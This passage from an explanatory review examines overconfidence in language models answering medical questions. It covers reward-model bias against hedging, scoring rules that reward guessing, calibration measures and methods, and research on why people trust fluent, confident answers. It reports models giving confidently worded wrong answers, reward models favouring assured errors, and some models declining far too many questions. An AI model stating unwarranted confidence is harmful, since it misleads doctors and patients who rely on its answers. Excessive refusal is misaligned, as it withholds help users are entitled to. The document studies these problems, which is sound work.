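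People's own preference against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's. In the reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When annotators compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated this mild dislike, but it scored only short openings, and the gap might be smaller for a full medical answer.

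The scores also show that the reward was highest for answers with no expression of confidence. This fits the behavior of 2023 chat models. Zhou and colleagues gave nine of them multiple-choice questions, and only about 5% of the answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it. Readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias with numbers. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, reward models consistently preferred the copy scored 7 to 10 over the one scored 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better of two different answers had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores. Language models trained on human preferences also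 gave confidence scores bunched near the top of the scale, while the versions from before that training gave a wider spread.

Both studies tested language models that are now long out of date, but newer work has found the same bias in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a sound reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and, last, a plain wrong one. Every reward model tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A correction to the models' internal calculations significantly reduced the bias.

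Models that reason before they answer may behave differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which summarizes several earlier studies, notes that models trained for long reasoning express uncertainty and change direction in ways that other models rarely do. A doctor who reads only the final answer may not see this. It is hard to know how far any of this applies to the leading chatbots, because their developers don't generally release their reward models.

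### Marking that rewards guessing

Developers also train and compare models on questions with known answers. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even one with a 5% chance earns more on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the rule in the question. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

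p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 version misprints the penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%. With a penalty of 3, the answer with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right | Score for "I don't know" |
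|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the harm an error could do. A medical student revising for an exam might want the model's best guess every time, while a doctor about to give an anticoagulant would not.

The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions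 and GPT-5-mini about −5, both below the score of zero for answering "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

In another test, four leading models used a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers and declined to answer if they differed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

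This shows that common tests penalize caution, but not how much the tests shape the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores, but nobody has shown that changing the tests would make commercial models hedge more. The scheme also covers only whether a model answers. A doctor with a difficult case rarely wants a bare "I don't know". A list of diagnoses, worded to reflect how likely each one is, would be more useful to her but much harder to mark.

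### Training that rewards accurate doubt

If training can reward assurance, it can also reward accurate doubt. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to give a confidence score that matches its chance of being right. The model first answers a trivia question, then gives its confidence c as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a value between 0 and 1. The reward is log(c) if the answer was right and log(1 − c) if it was wrong. (The software keeps c slightly away from 0 and 1, where one of the logarithms would be infinite.)

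Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. With natural logarithms, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns an average of

0.6 × log(0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.4) ≈ −0.67

A stated confidence of 0.9 scores −0.98 on average, because it slightly reduces the penalty for right answers but greatly increases the penalty for wrong ones. Stating too little confidence also lowers the average, with 0.3 scoring −0.87. The average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, whatever that chance is.

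Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that this training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to types of question the model had not trained on. They tested this transfer partly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. By design, the method changes only the confidence number and not the answers, so the model is wrong as often as before. It also teaches the model to add a number to a short answer, whereas a doctor's chatbot would need to adjust the wording of whole paragraphs.

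Another option is to correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. They also tried adjusting the reward model's scores during training without changing the model itself. Neither approach did well when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them on trivia questions, with gaps of 33 and 36 points, compared with 35 for Llama-3-8B without confidence training.

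Other researchers have trained models on a penalty scheme like the one in the table. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The paper's own method lets users set the confidence target in finer steps and largely preserved the models' general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

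### Do newer models decline to answer more often?

Some models have become more cautious about answering, but there is no general trend. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on leading models from four companies, with no instructions about guessing. Their published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the questions, GPT-5 about 7%, Grok 4 about 4% and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. On these figures, GPT-5 declined far less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini. All four models have successors, which may behave differently.

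The researchers also repeated the questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better to decline every question.

How often a model declines to answer depends only partly on how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer nearly a third of them and Gemma almost none.

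Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in the same test, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a severe limit on their usefulness. The paper recommends that a model that can't answer tell the user where to find reliable information. If the doctor asks about two rarely combined drugs, the model might suggest the manufacturer's prescribing information or a hospital pharmacist instead of giving a percentage.

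## Does a model's stated confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?

A doctor can't count on a chatbot to say "I don't know", so she needs another way to tell which answers to check. She can ask the model how sure it is. With the best recent models, the reply helps somewhat, but many models report high confidence whether their answers are right or wrong. Researchers have often predicted errors better from the model's internal probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

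### Three signals of uncertainty

Token probabilities come from the calculation that generates the text. For a multiple-choice question, the software computes a probability for each option's letter before it picks one, so a researcher can record that "B" had a probability of, say, 0.62. Some companies don't release these probabilities, even to programmers, so Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not get them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails*. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in free text, where one diagnosis can have several names.

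Stated confidence is much easier to get, because the user only has to ask. Bentegeac and colleagues told each model to give an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues sent each answer back to the model in a second prompt and asked for a confidence score. In both cases, the model generates a number such as "90" as text, just as it generates "pulmonary embolism", and the number need not match the probability the model assigned to the diagnosis.

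Agreement among repeated samples requires asking the same question several times in fresh chats. Since most of the differences between runs are only in the wording, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped the answers by meaning. A second program judges whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. The software then computes

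semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose that six of ten answers name pulmonary embolism in various wordings, three name pneumonia and one names pericarditis. The semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten named pulmonary embolism it would be 0, and if they named ten different conditions it would be 2.30. Without the grouping, ten rewordings of a single diagnosis would also score 2.30. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level measures, both on short questions and in longer text.

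In an ordinary chat window, a clinician sees only the model's stated confidence. If she has time, she can ask the same question in several new chats and check whether the answers agree, but she can't see token probabilities.

A model's wording can still be useful. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest mark to false certainty and a slightly better one to generic advice such as "please consult a doctor". It ranks both below an answer that names what is missing, for example by stating that the model can't exclude a certain condition without a chest X-ray. The doctor then knows what to do next. But according to the rubric, a suitable hedge in one case doesn't establish calibration, which requires predictions and known outcomes for many cases.

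### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a tool gives a confidence of 90% on each of 100 questions and is right on 70. The most common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

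Here all 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. ECE can depend on how many bins the researchers choose.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 30 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 100 = 0.25

Lower is better on both measures. A tool that always stated 50% confidence would also have a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy, so the high stated confidence is no better by this measure.

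In a well-known early result, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. These figures are for token probabilities, and GPT-4 is now mostly of historical interest.

### Why a calibrated tool may not show which answers to check

Now suppose a tool states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70 out of 100 right. Its ECE is 0. But if a doctor has time to check only 40 of the answers, the confidence scores can't help her choose which 40. If she chose at random, she would find 12 of the 30 errors on average.

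Another tool gives 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 right, and gives 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right. It is also right on 70 questions and perfectly calibrated. But if the doctor checks the 40 answers marked "40%", she finds 24 of the 30 errors.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

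| Confidence the tool gives | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 questions, 40% on 40 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Poor calibration can be easy to correct. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The probabilities the models gave to their answers were much too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.242 and 0.486. Dividing every answer option's score by a single fitted number, called a temperature, removed 82% to 93% of this error. It didn't make the models more accurate, because the highest-scoring option stayed the same.

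The confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, the more accurate of the two models, also partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The model got 43.9% of the English questions wrong overall, but only 9.8% of the fifth on which it was most confident. Mariya also had the software return a set of options large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. For Qwen in English, these sets contained about two and a half of the four options on average (63%), so an accurate statement of a weak model's uncertainty may not rule out many options.

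Sometimes a model's stated confidence gives no indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested several ways to improve the stated confidence of two small models answering questions about medical images. On MedXpertQA, a question set that requires several steps of clinical reasoning, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, whichever method was used.

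### Results on medical questions

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, which was right about 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 stated a confidence above 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

Token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all nine models. For GPT-4o, the most accurate, token probability had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The token-probability cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers rounded to 100%. Of the answers above it, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below it, so even a token probability of 97% was a warning sign. Rechecking every answer below the cut-off would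 have covered about 28% of the answers and caught 87% of the errors. The researchers chose the cut-off to suit these questions, though, so it might do less well on new ones.

Most of this difference did not show in the Brier scores. GPT-4o scored 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. But it answered 89% of the questions correctly, so stating 89% confidence for every answer would also have scored about 0.10. When a model is very accurate, its Brier score can look good even if its confidence is of little use for identifying errors.

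Boie and colleagues tested newer models, using 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Specialty affected calibration even more than the choice of model did. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A doctor who learned from dermatology questions how far to trust a model's stated confidence would trust it too much in preventive medicine.

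Each figure includes some noise. With only 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence every time would still have an average ECE of about 0.02 by chance. Underconfidence also raises ECE. A model that stated 80% confidence every time and was right 90% of the time would have an ECE of 0.10, so that score doesn't necessarily mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, as Boie and colleagues suggest it does. Their warning does fit the specialties where the models were overconfident.

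Doctors seldom ask multiple-choice questions, and the little evidence on longer answers is less encouraging. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy (0.124 at most). The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence, and the share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. The models are old and the task was communicating with patients, so the figures may not apply to doctors' questions.

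A model can also express uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written patient cases. Succi told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that the models were often much better at reaching the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of alternatives open.

### When information is missing

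Unlike most exam questions, a doctor's description of a patient may leave out information needed for an answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test how such gaps affect models' confidence, using 500 MedMCQA questions and five models.

In one experiment, researchers added warnings to the questions. In the strongest warning, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5% and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. The models were arguably right to keep their confidence nearly steady, because the researchers hadn't removed any information from the questions and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers, however, treat the small drops as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

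In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, half as often as GPT-4o (38%). However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, while GPT-4o's was still 86%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. So GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to give a wrong answer, but a doctor who looked at its stated confidence would have had more warning.

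Even this test removed only the right option and left all the clinical information in the question, so a sensible candidate might pick the nearest remaining option instead of claiming that the case lacked information. A better test would delete a finding from the case, such as a difference in blood pressure between the arms, which can point to a torn aorta, and check whether the model's confidence falls.

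In the same experiment, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence was far higher than its token probabilities when the right option was missing. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the average token probability of the options it chose was 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four options would give.

### Patients unlike those a model was tested on

Like a classifier, a language model may stay confident about patients unlike those in its training data. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he and his colleagues had seen a model make fluent recommendations for patients whose context it had never been trained on, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case.

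Lange gave no figures in the interview. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which Lange co-wrote, makes the case with historical examples and an imaginary system that warns a junior doctor it was trained mostly on patients younger than the 78-year-old he is seeing. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how a model's confidence changes with patients unlike those it was trained on.

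In a related experiment, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested BODHI, a framework that breaks a model's uncertainty into parts and applies rules about when the model should hedge or ask for more information. On 200 difficult health vignettes, the share of responses that included an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall response quality also improved, by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

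These results concern questions and hedging, so they don't confirm Lange's observation about numeric confidence, though a question about a missing test result may well be more useful to a doctor than a percentage. A model that asks for more information in 97% of cases also gives little indication of which cases are risky, unless nearly all of them are. According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, the framework begins by having the model evaluate its own certainty, which many models do poorly.

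### Has calibration improved with accuracy?

Calibration has improved between some generations of models. In Boie and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 85.7% with GPT-4o to 91.1% with GPT-5, and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, halved. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a larger improvement on their unaltered questions, where ECE fell from 0.119 to 0.040. GPT-4o made high-confidence errors on 18% of the questions and GPT-5 on 3.4%. GPT-5's average confidence was slightly below its accuracy.

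These medical studies tested nothing newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best evidence on somewhat later models comes from outside medicine. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were spatial puzzles or precise calculations, some asked for an exact word in a famous book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day.

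Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did no better than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367, which is far worse than random guessing and worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

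Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low (0.141). A hospital that switches to a cheaper version of a model, or lowers its reasoning effort to get faster answers, may therefore get less reliable confidence along with lower accuracy.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the models with the lowest Brier scores the best calibrated. That is a little loose, since the score also rewards discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 was actually underconfident on all four kinds of question, but the higher its stated confidence, the more often it was right. For a doctor who is deciding what to check, this matters more than whether "80%" means exactly 80%.

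### Why repeated answers can agree and still be wrong

Sampling a model several times avoids relying on its stated confidence. This works best when the model is in effect guessing, because guesses tend to differ from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect this kind of error, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulation. They say it detects only a subset of hallucinations, and it can't flag an error that the model repeats every time.

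A model repeats an error when it has learned something false. For example, doctors were once taught not to give beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, to patients with heart failure. Trials later showed that the drugs help many of these patients live longer. If a model had learned mainly from the older textbooks, it could advise against beta-blockers in ten samples out of ten. The semantic entropy would be 0, the token probabilities would probably be high, and the model would most likely state high confidence if asked, so none of the three signals would reveal the error.

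Information missing from the prompt can have the same effect. If the doctor with the chest-pain patient doesn't mention that his pain spreads to his back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta, that detail will be missing each time she repeats the prompt. She could conclude from five matching answers that the diagnosis wasn't a chance result of sampling, but not that it was right.

In an extreme case from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), the sampling-based confidence of Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 1.000 on questions about medical images with a limited choice of answers, meaning its repeated answers essentially always agreed. Only 80.3% of them were right, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5, so agreement did not help identify the errors. The 2-billion-parameter version was slightly less accurate (78.6%) and slightly less consistent, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.607.

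In that family, the larger model's errors were harder to detect by repeating the question, as Pinhanez and colleagues also found with Llama on general-knowledge questions. This doesn't happen in every family. InternVL3-38B was right on 82.5% of the same kind of question, with an average confidence of 0.871. Its AUROC was 0.695, about the same as the 2-billion-parameter version's 0.686. A hospital that wanted to use repeated sampling as a safeguard would have to test it on its chosen model.

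## Why do people take fluent language as a sign of knowledge?

A doctor who reads a single answer in a chat window has to judge it by its wording and by what she already knows. Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read and speakers who sound sure. Both habits make sense among people, but they can mislead someone reading a model's answer.

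### Why easy reading feels true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as if they had guessed, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

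Phrasing can have a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than versions without the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". The effect shrank when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's claim from its wording.

One explanation is that people generally encounter true statements more often than false ones, and familiar statements are easier to read. Ease of reading is then weak evidence of truth, and people may learn from experience to use it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on easy-to-read statements that were false and hard-to-read statements that were true. Afterwards, the participants judged easy-to-read statements less likely to be true. A doctor could presumably learn to discount polished prose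 too, but only if she regularly found out which polished answers had been wrong.

Some evidence suggests that readability also affects how people judge medical answers. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT study in which participants read answers to medical questions from doctors and from AI, without knowing which was which. They found the AI answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when the guidance was wrong. But the AI answers differed from the doctors' in content too, so the preference can't be attributed to fluency alone.

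### Why people believe assured speakers

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. One gave probabilities that matched his record, and the other gave more extreme ones than his record justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

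People can abandon the heuristic when they learn that a confident speaker was wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that each had made a mistake. They then found the confident witness less credible, because she had been sure of something false.

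Confidence is useful information among colleagues partly because a cardiologist who is often sure and wrong will lose their trust, which gives her a reason to say when she is unsure. She may also unintentionally reveal gaps in her knowledge, since people who barely know a subject tend to hesitate and muddle the terms.

Suppose a colleague is right in 80% of difficult cases. She sounds sure in 90% of the cases where she is right, but in only 30% of those where she is wrong. When she sounds sure, the chance that she is right is

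(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

Suppose a doctor's colleague is right in 80% of cases. When the colleague sounds sure, the chance that she is right is 92%, and when she hesitates, it is only 36%. Suppose a language model is also right in 80% of cases, but sounds sure 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The chance that a sure-sounding answer from the model is right is still 80%, but a doctor who judged the model as she judges her colleague would put it at 92%.

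Real models' wording is sometimes more informative than this. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used confident wording, and that two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

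### The gap between what models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its prose. The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through the research volunteer website Prolific. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subjects. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, computed from token probabilities that the participants couldn't see.

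In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models normally gave. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of confidence, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

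The token probabilities helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but very little of that information reached participants through the prose. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that participants' estimates matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably made this worse, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

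In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. Each explanation described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and was long, short or very short. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The very short ones gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

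Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones). Processing fluency doesn't easily explain the effect of length, because a long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one. Perhaps people assume that anyone who can write 100 words about an answer must know something about it, which is usually true of a person.

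Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so people can make good use of such wording. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They had agreed with the model in 82% of their responses, and when they chose a different answer they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. A warning is of limited use to someone who has no better answer, but a doctor with a doubtful diagnosis can order another test or call a colleague.

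### How people read plain and confident answers

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure capital cities, with only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on about 10% of the hedged openings and nearly 90% of the confident ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain openings such as "The answer is", which suggests that people can assume an answer is certain without being told so.

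The researchers then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds in which they saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. When the wording always matched the accuracy of the answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the last 30, even though the wording was reliable again. A group that had seen five correct but hedged answers recovered fully, to 98%.

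These groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Still, a few confident errors seem to have made people worse at using the wording even when it became informative. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home on a model's advice may not learn for days, if ever, that it was wrong.

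Rathi and colleagues ran a similar test with 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, and again saw only the opening words of the model's answers. On average, participants relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time.

To estimate how often this would lead people into error, the researchers defined

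overreliance risk = reliance rate × overconfidence rate

The reliance rate is how often people relied on confidently worded answers, and the overconfidence rate is the share of a model's confidently worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Language | Reliance rate | Overconfidence rate | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
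| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

In English, about 11 of every 100 confidently worded answers from GPT-4o were wrong, and the measure predicts that people would rely on seven or eight of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

These figures are projections, because no participant saw a wrong answer. The reliance rates come from the geography questions and the overconfidence rates from a separate set of exam questions. Multiplying them assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. This may be roughly true of someone who knows nothing about the subject, but a doctor who read the whole answer would reject some errors, so her risk would be lower. The measure also covers only confidently worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers even though the prompt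 asked for expressions of certainty or doubt.

Hedging may also discourage reliance less in some languages than in others. GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers commonly soften statements they believe, so readers may take a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt.

### What happens when the answer begins with "I'm not sure, but"

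Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging in AI answers to medical questions. They recruited 404 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each person eight difficult yes-or-no questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, selected so that half were wrong. Some answers began with a first-person hedge for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and an impersonal hedge for another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

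| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically non-significant effects. Most of the gain from first-person hedges came from questions the AI got wrong, so hedging reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it. On those questions, people who saw unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI.

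This may be partly because a ready answer discouraged people from checking. Only 19% of people who saw unhedged answers reported doing their own internet search, compared with 93% of those without AI. One participant described the confidence heuristic almost exactly: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

It is surprising that the hedges helped at all, because Kim and colleagues placed them at random, on right and wrong answers alike. They probably helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra doubt was worthwhile. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 8.4 points higher on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was wrong, and 3.0 points lower when it was right. If the same differences held for a tool that was right 90% of the time, random hedging would change accuracy by

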